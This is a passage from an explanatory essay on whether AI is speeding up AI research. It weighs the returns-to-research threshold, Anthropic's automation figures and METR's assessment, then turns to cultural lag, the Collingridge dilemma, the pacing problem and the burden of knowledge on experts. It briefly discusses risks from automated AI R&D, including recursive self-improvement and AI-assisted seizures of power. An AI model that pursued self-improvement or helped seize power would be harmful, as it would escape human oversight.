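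But the result depends on the threshold researchers choose. In another study, of 41 million papers, the share scoring above 0 fell from nearly 50 per cent in 1965 to under 20 per cent in 2020. At the postwar growth rate, annual output rose about 15-fold over those 55 years, so the number of papers scoring above 0 would have risen about sixfold. Discovery therefore grows rapidly under this loose threshold but stays constant under a strict one. Both counts are probably too low for recent years, because longer reference lists reduce the scores of newer papers.

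None of these measures supports acceleration in the strong sense, meaning a growth rate that keeps rising. A sixfold rise over 55 years is about 3 per cent a year, slower than the growth of the literature. Correcting the CD index makes the decline smaller, but Vincent Ginis, who led the VUB team, told the university that the team's results do not mean science is becoming more groundbreaking. The two sides disagree about whether the typical paper has become less original, but E could be below 1 whichever side is right.

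The records also provide little evidence about AI. Most disruption series stop around 2010, and a five-year score for a paper published in 2026 will not be complete until 2031. Paper counts are available sooner but are becoming less reliable, because researchers who use language models post 36 to 60 per cent more manuscripts, according to a study described in Persuasion's *The Real Reason Science Is Broken*.

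## Evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research so far

Most counts of papers and patents end before AI was doing much research. AI companies have far more recent records of their own work, and economists and outside testers have begun using these records to estimate whether the feedback loop in AI research can sustain itself.

### Three factors and a threshold

If AI did all the research, progress would accelerate whenever r, the returns to research effort, was above 1. People still do much of it, so Cunningham and colleagues use a more general condition. With staff and computing power fixed, progress accelerates if

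(returns to research effort) × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of algorithms on capability) > 1

Here r is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Efficiency doubles when a company needs half as much computing power to train an equally good model. The other two factors measure how much more research a company gets done when its models become more capable, and how much more capable the models become when the algorithms improve.

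If algorithms become 1 per cent more efficient, the models improve, research effort rises, and the extra effort produces a further gain in efficiency. If that further gain is larger than 1 per cent, the growth rate rises. Under the full automation described earlier, doubling efficiency doubles the research force, so the last two factors multiply to 1 and the result depends only on r.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. The index has risen by about 4.5 points for each doubling of training compute, the computing power used in training, and they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. They set r at 1 because efficiency has tripled each year while the numbers of researchers and chips have each roughly tripled. To reach the break-even threshold, research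 effort must then double with each 4.5-point gain, or grow by about 15 per cent a point with continuous compounding. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching to the newer model raised its research productivity by 15 per cent.

The estimate of what has happened so far starts in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies had not yet clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic staff have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is a compound gain of about 9 per cent per point. With that figure, the three factors multiply to about 0.56, well short of the threshold of 1. Research effort would have had to rise roughly tenfold to reach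 it.

### Why the true figure could be higher or lower

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. The gain also applies to people's own tasks, which are only part of research, so a company whose engineers work four times as fast does not get four times as much research done.

However, 9 per cent is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful. If the first 8 points had brought no gain and the last 8 all of it, the recent figure would be 17 per cent, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is rising and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

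The threshold also depends on r. The tripling of efficiency each year is a 2024 estimate for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text. A 2026 estimate for the whole process of building a model is a tenfold gain a year. If research effort still tripled each year, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7 per cent, below the estimated 9 per cent. Another estimate, of a 2.5-fold gain a year for pretraining at the largest scale, would raise the threshold to 18 per cent. Research effort may also be growing faster than threefold a year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power spent on running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Faster growth in effort lowers r unless efficiency also grows faster.

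A company's budget gives another way to estimate the effect of capability on research effort. In a simple model, the effect equals the share of research spending that goes to running AI, multiplied by the value of one ECI point relative to running more copies of the same AI. Older estimates imply a value of 15 to 30 per cent per point. At those values, a company would have to spend between half and all of its research budget on running AI to pass the 15 per cent threshold, but no company publishes the share it spends.

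The effect of algorithms on capability may weaken too. Some algorithms work much better in very large training runs, so a burst of discoveries might achieve little until a company bought the chips to use them. Cunningham and colleagues add that researchers may have found such algorithms because companies kept buying chips, and could look for different ones if chips ran short. The condition also leaves out a second loop, in which better models earn revenue that pays for more computing power. This would make acceleration easier to sustain.

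### Estimates of r and the cost of experiments

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated values of r between 1.2 and 1.9 from past progress in three subfields of AI. According to Chan and colleagues, they measured research effort by counting the different people who had published papers in each subfield. The 90 per cent ranges are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so only one lies wholly above 1.

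Measuring a subfield's research effort by counting its authors makes the estimate of r too high if the subfield also draws on ideas from a neighbouring one that is growing faster. Its real research effort has then grown faster than the count. The estimate is too low if the neighbour is growing more slowly.

Computing power is a more serious problem, because it grew along with the number of authors and researchers need it for experiments. One estimate is that OpenAI spent only 10 per cent of its research computing power in 2024 on final training runs and the rest on training that did not go directly into a public product. Another is that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If salaries and computing power grew at the same rate and contributed in proportion to their cost, people would account for a third of the estimated returns, and r for labour alone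 would be 0.4 to 0.6. This is only an illustration, but r for labour alone is the relevant figure if AI multiplies the number of researchers while the number of chips stays fixed.

A shortage of chips would slow research more if useful experiments must be large. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu found that a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Better algorithms would not help, because they reduce the computing power needed for experiments and training runs by the same proportion. But researchers already predict the results of large runs from much smaller ones, and a larger research force might learn to do this better. Whitfill and Wu also used changes in the relative prices of labour and computing power to estimate how easily labour can replace computing power, but their results were inconclusive.

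METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has some evidence on the effect of buying more AI labour. In a contest to speed up the training of a small language model called NanoGPT, each 1 per cent improvement costs about $2,500 in human labour. AI agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Cunningham and colleagues infer that agents quickly exhaust the easy improvements. The evidence covers only one task, and the agents' progress curve comes from a single run.

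### What Anthropic reports about its own automation

Anthropic has published more figures about its own automation than most companies.

| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of approved code written by AI | Low single digits, January 2025 | Over 80%, May 2026 | How much the code matters |
| Code merged per person per day | 2021–24 average | 8 times as much, spring 2026 | Quality and wordiness |
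| Research and development work that AI finishes with only high-level supervision | 1%, March 2026 | 26%, August 2026 | How hard or valuable the work is |

All three figures rise quickly, but they measure activity rather than discovery. An AI that writes most of the code may be writing the parts that matter least to progress. The rise from 1 to 26 per cent is the most relevant to the feedback loop because it describes whole pieces of work. People still decide which pieces are worth doing, however.

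The METR researcher Kwa (2026) tried to estimate how much the eightfold rise in code had increased researchers' output. In every standard economic model Kwa used, coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree with this conclusion. The calculation assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025, which is doubtful because GitHub developers who adopted AI wrote 17 times as many lines but published only 30 per cent more releases.

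Workers' own estimates have a similar weakness, because people with AI do extra tasks that would not otherwise have been worth doing. They finish those tasks many times faster, which inflates the speed figure but brings the employer little benefit. A survey by METR (2026) therefore distinguished the speed of a task from the value of the result.

Experiments avoid this problem, but researchers now struggle to run them. In early 2025 METR found that experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI, with a range of 2 to 39 per cent. METR (2026) judged that AI was probably speeding programmers up by early 2026. But METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who took part, and it could not reliably time programmers who ran several agents at once. It called the new data very weak evidence of the size of the speedup.

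### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The most direct outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, from November 2026. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

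The estimate relies mainly on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which includes models the company has not released. Scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests this last figure differs from 1.9 because Anthropic's earlier scores may understate its earlier models, or because its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

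METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It guesses, with great uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of it, and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, Anthropic employees put their productivity with the newest internal model at about 12 times what it would be without AI. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because employees gave them with little thought and an individual's gain is not the same as the company's, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

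The benchmark result is also hard to reconcile with Cunningham and colleagues' calibration. In their model, training compute and algorithmic efficiency contribute equally to a model's score. If training compute keeps growing 4.5-fold a year, as it has for most of the time since 2010, and algorithmic efficiency used to triple each year, then algorithmic efficiency would have to grow about 30-fold in a year for the index to rise 1.9 times as fast as before. Either algorithms have improved far faster than before, or part of the gain came from training models on the kinds of task in the index. METR accepts that the index may exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check.

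The comparison period also matters. Epoch AI found that the best ECI scores began to grow almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new training method, discovered mostly by people, therefore produced a speed-up similar in size to the recent one. METR's baseline begins at about that date, so the recent speed-up comes on top of the earlier one, but it could also be a single step rather than the start of a continuing rise.

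Even a true doubling caused entirely by AI would not show that the loop sustains itself. Anthropic kept adding people and chips throughout, and a large one-time increase in research effort can double the pace while the three factors still multiply to less than 1. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, extrapolates from the assessment to AI that fully automates its own improvement in less than a year, which requires the pace to keep rising. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in the next twelve months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work, and it isn't confident in that conclusion.

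### Tests that outsiders can run

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. To estimate it, METR's researchers record how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, then fit a curve to the model's success rate on tasks of different lengths. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025 and is now up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. METR needed the new set because the old one was unreliable above 16 hours, according to a note to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

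A 27-hour horizon means that the model fails half of the tasks that take a person that long. It doesn't mean that the model can replace a researcher for 27 hours, because the tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares such trends with records of how OpenAI and Google staff use AI at work. Inside OpenAI, the length of task that AI could complete 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart had implied. These records depend partly on which tasks employees choose to give AI, but they include the unclear goals and messy conditions that benchmarks leave out.

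The November update therefore also covers tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Tests of whether AI can do original research have had mixed results. Chenglei Si and colleagues (2025), cited by Cunningham and colleagues, found that AI's ideas for AI research earned high ratings compared with people's ideas, but a high rating doesn't show that an idea works. Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra (2026) examined four attempts at autonomous research and found weaknesses in the AI's research taste and in how it carried out the work. Chan and colleagues describe an automated system that came up with ideas, ran experiments and wrote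 a paper that passed peer review at a workshop, where standards can be laxer than at the main conference.

Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) tested the whole research process in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents two questions from unpublished work, so the agents could not have learned the answers in training, and asked the researchers who did that work to judge the resulting papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers rejected both papers. A second model with different supporting software failed in the same ways. Two questions are a small sample, and researchers may favour their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues recorded their predictions before the runs to guard against hindsight (MINT Research, *Evaluations and Measurement*, 2026).

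These results are compatible with METR's findings at Anthropic, where employees said that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, not by working alone. An assistant that does the engineering can greatly increase research effort while people choose the questions. But as engineering takes less effort, the choice of questions limits progress more, and further improvements add less to research effort unless AI also learns to choose well. Outside tests may also be out of date, because they use public models and companies have stronger ones.

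### The figures that only companies have

Cunningham and colleagues list the data that would narrow the estimates of the three factors:

- The computing power that companies have used to train models since 2024, which would show how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing.
- How research spending divides between people, experiments and running AI, and how fast each part is growing. This would improve the estimate of r.
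- The share of technical advances that AI produces, and how much more research teams get done when they switch to a more capable model.

A controlled trial inside a company would give the best evidence on the last of these. Companies could also test how far computing power limits research by giving randomly chosen teams more labour or more chips, although this would be expensive.

Even when outsiders see such data, they may not be able to publish it. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the removals make METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies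 how to speed up.

The missing detail matters because small differences in wording can hide how close a company is to a threshold. In a public report of August 2026, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than a doubling. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic called it plausible in the private version that the overall speed-up exceeded a factor of 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

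Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies ask their research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both. Doing so would reveal no technical secrets and cost almost nothing.

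## Do institutions lag behind technology? The main positions

If METR is right that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before, people have less time to make rules for those models. People worried that laws and customs trail behind inventions long before AI. Ogburn named this delay "cultural lag" and, unlike most people who have repeated the claim since, tried to measure it in years.

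### Half a century of accidents

Ogburn separated a society's material culture, such as its factories, machines and houses, from its "adaptive culture", the laws, customs and institutions through which people adjust to those things. The material culture usually changes first. To measure a lag, he needed the date when material conditions changed, the date when the adaptive culture caught up, and evidence that people were worse off between those dates than before or after.

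His fullest example is the treatment of injured workers in the United States. Under the common law, which judges develop case by case, an injured worker had to sue the employer for negligence. Ogburn thought this suited an economy of farms and hand tools, where accidents were few. Railways and factories made accidents common, but from about 1840 judges let employers escape liability by showing that a fellow worker had caused the accident, that the injured worker had been careless, or that anyone who took the job accepted its risks.

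Workers' compensation laws replaced lawsuits with an almost automatic payment based on the injury. No state had a general law of this kind in force before 1910. By 1915, 22 states did, and by January 1922, 42 of the 48 did. Ogburn therefore concluded that the law caught up around 1915.

The starting date took more guesswork, because nobody had counted the early accidents. Ogburn took the 1913 death rate of about one industrial worker in a thousand per year and applied it to the 3.5 million men who worked in industry, transport and trade in 1870. He estimated 3,500 deaths in that year, along with about 100,000 injuries that kept a worker from working for at least four weeks, and 300,000 deaths over the forty years to 1910. He concluded that the country had needed compensation laws since some time between 1850 and 1870, and had got them about half a century late.

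The old system did serve injured workers badly in the meantime. In 44 per cent of 902 accidents that New York's labour department investigated, the worker received no compensation. In Illinois, only 53 per cent of the injured workers who received money got it within two years.

The fifty-year figure depends on Ogburn's judgement of how many accidents were enough to justify a law. Comparing countries avoids that judgement. Germany had a compensation system in 1884, and most of western Europe followed before 1910, so the United States took about 30 years longer than Germany.

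Americans could have copied the German plan, so the delay did not come from a shortage of ideas. Ogburn blamed the way society was divided. Workers felt the need for the law, but the whole electorate had to agree to it, and employers would have to pay. Most state legislatures met only every two years, and courts struck down early laws in Maryland, Montana and New York. Most of these obstacles would have existed even if machines had changed more slowly.

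### Adjusted to what?

In 1957 Ogburn defined a lag as a case in which one of two related parts of culture changes earlier or more than the other, leaving the two less well adjusted to each other than before. Critics objected that nobody can identify a lag without first deciding what good adjustment would be. Most people today would agree with Ogburn about industrial accidents. But he also suggested that the family, trade unions, representative government and relations between countries were lagging, and someone content with the old arrangements would see no lag.

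One of Ogburn's examples, the Hopi people of Arizona, shows the difficulty. They lived on top of steep, flat-topped hills, probably for safety from raids. The raids ended in the 1860s, but many Hopi stayed, and women still carried water up several hundred feet each day. Ogburn counted this as a lag of about fifty years, though he admitted that it was not clear why the Hopi lived there. If they had other reasons for staying, he was counting a choice he would not have made as a lag.

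He conceded much of this himself. He wrote that whether an institution has become badly adapted is often "a matter of argument and opinion". An existing arrangement will appear to lag once somebody thinks of a better one, and not every proposed reform is an improvement. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology* argues that this ambiguity helped make the idea popular from the 1920s to the 1950s by letting social scientists take sides on social issues while appearing impartial. Osborne, in *Cultural Lag Does Not Exist*, finds a similar bias, an assumption that change brings moral progress. Brinkman and Brinkman, economists who consider the concept useful, acknowledge the complaint that a theory containing lags "can be reconciled with virtually any configuration".

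The standard of adjustment can come from the society being studied, however, rather than from the researcher. Nearly every American state adopted compensation laws within about a decade, so Americans themselves came to judge the old rules worse. The idea of lag therefore works best in hindsight, after a society has settled the question, and is much weaker in current disputes, where people most often invoke it.

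### Too early to know, too late to change

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge gave a different reason why societies struggle to govern inventions. While a technology is new, it is easy to change, but people can't foresee the harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, so much else depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. This is now known as the Collingridge dilemma. He gave the example of a British royal commission in the early twentieth century, which thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

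Unlike the theory of cultural lag, Collingridge's dilemma does not assume that lawmakers are slow, because even a parliament that could pass a law overnight would not know what to put in it. Many later writers have taken the dilemma as a reason to restrict new technologies before they spread. Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would help much and recommended choices that are easy to reverse, so that people could correct mistakes once they found them.

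The dilemma applies more strongly to the design of a technology than to rules about who pays for its damage. Once cities have spread along roads, removing the cars means rebuilding the cities, but compensating injured workers did not require redesigning factories. By 1884 Americans knew about the harm and a remedy, and the remaining obstacle was political.

### The pacing problem makes two claims

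Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011), in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, gave the modern lag view its usual name, the pacing problem. The book makes two claims that need separate evidence, that technology is changing faster than it used to and that legislatures, regulators and courts are responding more slowly than they used to.

Marchant cites exponential growth in computing power, internet connections, the reading and writing of DNA, and the detail of brain scans as evidence of technology's faster pace. These are strong examples of fast growth, but exponential growth has a constant growth rate, not a rising one. They also come from some of the fastest-moving fields.

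The philosopher Peter French warns in the book's foreword that a growing lag would eventually make law and ethics an "irrelevant antique". Steady growth alone would not have this effect, because an institution with a constant delay always deals with the same share of what is known, but a longer delay shrinks that share. If knowledge doubles every ten years, lengthening the delay from five years to ten cuts the share from 71 per cent to 50. The claim that law has slowed down therefore matters at least as much as the more familiar claim about technology.

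Evidence that institutions lag behind technology comes mostly from American administrative law. In 1992 the legal scholar Thomas McGarity described how cost-benefit studies, reviews by other parts of government and the threat of lawsuits had made it harder for agencies to issue rules. Lawyers call this ossification. Scholars disagree about whether it shows up in the records. Jason and Susan Webb Yackee examined federal rule-making from 1950 to 1990 in *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012) and found only limited evidence of a serious slowdown. The legal scholar Richard Pierce replied that ossification was real.

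Marchant and colleagues also give an example in which the law was rigid rather than slow. The US Congress tied a set of air-quality requirements to one particular ozone standard, although the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to update its standards regularly. When the standard changed, enforcing the old requirements as written would have been absurd. Congress could have avoided this by drafting the law differently, without acting any faster.

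### Law among the causes of technology

In all of these accounts, technology moves first and law responds. Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science, technology and law at Harvard, disputes this in *Science at the Bar* (1995) and later books. She argues that courts and legislatures help decide which technologies people build, who owns them and which risks count, and that new technologies in turn change the law.

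Biotechnology illustrates the argument. Ananda Chakrabarty, who worked at General Electric, applied for a patent on a bacterium he had altered to break down crude oil. The patent office refused to let him patent the bacterium because it was alive. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled in his favour by five votes to four, and the prospect of owning engineered organisms helped to attract investors to an industry that barely existed. Patent law was therefore in place early and helped to create the industry that later needed safety rules, though the law might seem late to someone who considers only those rules.

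French's foreword opens with another example, although he uses it to support the lag view. In November 1811, English weavers who called themselves followers of General Ludd began to smash the machines that were replacing them. French writes that institutions have failed to match the pace of technology ever since. Yet within months Parliament acted to protect the machines' owners by making machine-breaking punishable by death, and the authorities hanged at least 24 Luddites.

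American judges had also acted early on industrial accidents, by giving employers new defences against lawsuits. If Jasanoff is right, the 30-year gap between Germany and the United States remains, but its explanation changes, because a word like "lag" makes a decision to favour one group look like slowness.

### Four problems instead of one lag

Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, objects to the image of a race between law and technology because it assumes that their progress can be measured on the same scale. She prefers to ask what goes wrong when people can do something new. Many inventions, such as the electric can opener, cause no legal problems. She sorts the problems that do arise into four kinds.

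The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, is a good test of her list. Dickinson (2026) recounts its history in *Law Proofing the Future*.

| Problem | Meaning | The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act |
|---|---|---|
| New conduct | Lawmakers may need to ban, limit or encourage something new | Congress acted in 1984 and 1986, while computers were still unfamiliar to most people |
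| Uncertain application | Nobody is sure how an existing rule applies | Courts disagreed for decades over whether an employee who broke an office policy "exceeded authorized access" |
| Badly fitting scope | A rule covers too much or too little | After 1996 the Act covered almost any machine connected to the internet, so on a broad reading checking private email at work could be a crime |
| Obsolescence | The reason for a rule has gone | Computers are no longer rare and sensitive machines, but people still need protection from break-ins |

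The Supreme Court narrowed the Act in 2021, in a case about a police officer who had looked up a licence plate for personal reasons. The officer was allowed to use the database, though not for that purpose, and the Court ruled six to three that this was not a crime under the Act. The dissenting justices objected that the majority was interpreting words Congress wrote in the 1980s according to how people used computers in 2021.

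Congress wrote its rules early, so calling this a lag would miss most of what happened. The trouble came from a broad phrase, which Congress extended to far more machines in 1996, just before computers and smartphones became nearly universal. The only long delay came afterward, when courts took 25 years to settle what the phrase meant. Three of the four problems fit the case well. Obsolescence fits only partly, because the Act's purpose is still current even though its assumptions are outdated.

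Bennett Moses also uses her list to argue against a popular remedy, writing laws that name no particular technology. Such a law may treat existing technologies fairly and still fail when people start to do something its drafters never imagined. For example, Congress tried to make the American copyright law of 1976 neutral between technologies, but home video recorders and later digital streaming still produced disputes that nobody had foreseen. Bennett Moses concludes that courts, agencies and law reform bodies have to keep adjusting the rules, however they are drafted.

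Crootof and Ard (2021), in *Structuring Techlaw*, sort the difficulties similarly, into doubts about how a law applies, whether it still achieves its aims, and which institution has the authority and competence to decide. The last category is missing from Bennett Moses's four, and it matters because a problem can go unsolved while a court, an agency and a legislature each expect another to deal with it.

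### The case for doing less

Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, accepts that lawmaking is slow but concludes that lawmakers should not try to keep up with technology. Dickinson says people marvel at a new technology, then fear it, then pass laws against it, as they did with the printing press and comic books. Dickinson argues that lawmakers can't know how a technology will develop, that the companies with the most at stake help write the rules, and that procedures make bad rules hard to remove. Dickinson adds that existing law on fraud, negligence, contracts and property already applies to new inventions.

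Early rules can also strengthen the firms they are meant to restrain. A 2024 Mississippi law required social media platforms to verify users' ages. The small platform Bluesky withdrew from the state, and Mastodon, another small network, said it did not have the means to comply. Large companies can more easily absorb the cost of compliance.

Dickinson makes a good case that early and specific laws have hidden drawbacks. But we can't tell from the historical examples how often those drawbacks outweigh the benefits, because most are cases where the fear now looks foolish. A fair test would also include early laws that prevented serious harm, which are harder to find because the harm never happened.

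Ogburn's case challenges the idea that general law is enough. The law of negligence was the kind of old, flexible, judge-made law that Dickinson recommends, and for decades it left many injured workers with nothing. Dickinson could reply that compensation laws fit the article's recommendation that legal change be "rare, modest, and general", because they applied to industry in general, not to one machine, and legislators passed them only once the harm was clear. It would still be unclear how many accidents should happen before legislators act.

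Crootof and Ard explain why waiting to regulate a technology favours some groups over others. If lawmakers allow a technology until someone proves it harmful, the people it harms must organise and campaign for a rule, whereas if lawmakers restrict it until someone proves it safe, those who hope to profit must do that work. Whether a country is quicker to correct a mistaken permission or a mistaken restriction depends on which group has more money and influence. In the United States before 1910, injured workers had much less of both than their employers.

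### Does adoption leave enough time?

The most prominent argument that institutions can cope with AI is that inventions affect society only as fast as people learn to use them. In 1933, Ogburn, who made the idea of cultural lag famous, and his colleague S. Colum Gilfillan looked for such a delay and, according to Godin, found that inventions took a median of 33 years to go from first conception to commercial readiness. A 1937 report for the American government, which Ogburn helped to write, concluded that this interval gave people time to study and plan.

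The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) make this argument about AI in *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades. They separate the invention of AI methods from the development of useful products, the decision to adopt those products, and the slow spread of new ways of working. Factory owners needed about forty years to gain much from electricity, because they first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers. In hospitals and other places where mistakes are dangerous, safety requirements slow adoption further.

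Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish how many people use AI from how much they use it. In an August 2024 survey, about 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. If change comes over decades, governments have time to learn from experience. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, meaning the ability to limit and recover from harm, over drastic restrictions based on forecasts.

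That survey is now old, and programming has since tested the argument harder, with mixed results. The gap between how much code AI users write and how much software they release fits the idea that the later steps limit the pace. But the company that doubled its merged code also adapted its review process within a year. An organisation that works entirely on computers can evidently change much faster than a factory owner who had to move walls, though hospitals and courts may be more like the factory.

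In later essays, Narayanan and Kapoor stressed that "normal" did not mean minor or predictable. They wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) with the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. Both sides agreed that AI that can do nearly everything people can do would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it soon. They disagree mainly about whether that will happen, and less about what would follow.

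William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI able to do research could compress a century of technological progress into a decade or less. They say governments would then have to make a rapid series of decisions that would be hard to reverse, on issues including new weapons, seizures of power with the help of AI, claims to resources in space, and the moral status of digital minds.

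To illustrate this, they imagine the events of the past century happening ten times as fast while people think and negotiate at their usual speed. The three years from the start of the Manhattan Project to the bombing of Hiroshima shrink to less than four months, and the thirteen days of the Cuban Missile Crisis to 31 hours. The thought experiment shows what the problem would look like, but it is not evidence that the problem will arise. The forecast assumes that research will speed up about tenfold and that physical experiments, factories and money won't hold it back. Economists who study weak links dispute both assumptions.

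MacAskill and Moorhouse want work on institutions to begin now, including on AI tools that help officials reason and decide faster. They don't think people can leave these problems to more capable AI later, because some decisions would come before such AI was available or trustworthy, and some opportunities would already have closed. An agreement on territory in space, for example, would be easier to negotiate before anyone could claim any.

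### Where the positions part

Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with MacAskill and Moorhouse partly about how many people must use a technology before it does serious harm. Ogburn held that an invention's social effects depend on how often people use it, and Godin quotes his remark that one person driving through a city "has no particular social effect". Slow adoption gives institutions time to deal with harms that grow with use, such as industrial accidents, traffic and the loss of jobs. It gives much less protection against a weapon that a single government or group could use, because the harm could come with the first user. Someone can consistently expect AI to spread slowly through hospitals and still want early rules for AI that helps people design pathogens.

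Collingridge worried that a technology would become hard to change because societies would build themselves around it before they understood it. Dickinson worries that the same will happen with laws. Both happen, and the better policy depends on which mistake is easier to undo. A single court decision narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, though that took 25 years. The deaths of workers while American states waited to copy Germany could not be reversed.

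Ogburn and his critics disagree about who decides that an institution has fallen behind. Bennett Moses's four problems make this question easier to answer, because lawyers can often agree that a rule is unclear even when they disagree about what it should be. But calling a rule too broad, or saying that new conduct needs a law, still requires a view about what the law is for.

The positions also differ on whether institutions can use new technology to speed themselves up. Programmers did so when they automated much of their code review. MacAskill and Moorhouse hope governments can do something similar with analysis and negotiation. Ogburn's account of delay suggests a limit, because in a democracy people must become familiar with a reform before they accept it. AI could draft a compensation law in seconds, but the American delay came from the time voters, legislators and judges took to agree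 to one.

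## Can experts still check and understand what is found?

Before experts can advise a legislature or a court about a discovery, they must learn enough to judge it, and there is more to learn every year. The economist Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones of the growth equation) built a theory on this in *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’* (2008). Newton wrote that he had seen further by standing on the shoulders of giants. Benjamin Jones added that one must first climb up to them, and that the climb gets longer as knowledge grows.

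### Longer training, narrower experts, larger teams

An inventor can respond by studying for longer, or by learning a smaller part of the field and relying on colleagues for the rest. Jones gives the example of the microprocessor, which was Ted Hoff's idea and which he developed with Stan Mazor. They did not really know how to turn their design into a working chip, and perhaps the only person in the world who did was Federico Faggin.

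Jones used 2.1 million American patents from 1975 to 1999, and the ages of about 55,000 inventors, to study how inventors were changing. He measured specialisation by how often solo inventors switched technical fields between patents. He estimated how much knowledge a patent builds on by counting the patents it cites, the patents those cite, and so on.

| Measure | Change over time | Where a patent rests on more knowledge |
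|---|---|---|
| Inventors per patent | From 1.73 to 2.33 | Larger teams |
| Age at first patent | Up 0.66 years per decade | Almost the same |
| Lone inventors' switches between fields | Down about 6% per decade | Fewer switches |

Teams grew in all 36 technology categories that Jones examined, so the trend does not just reflect a shift towards industries that use big teams.

Surprisingly, inventors in a deep field such as drugs start no later than people who design amusement devices. The average starting age is about 29 in almost every category. Jones's explanation is that people weigh the income a field offers against the study it demands, so few would enter one that took many more years to learn for the same reward. Inventors in deep fields therefore study for about as long as everyone else and learn a narrower part of their field. Suppose four inventors together cover the knowledge behind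 a type of drug. If the amount to learn doubles and nobody studies for longer, each inventor covers half the share, and the team needs eight.

The age data are the weakest part. Jones matched names and postcodes to public records but found birth dates for only a quarter of the inventors he looked up, and that quarter was not a random sample. Teams might also have grown because cheap travel and communication made collaboration easier, but that would not explain why they are larger where chains of citations are longer.

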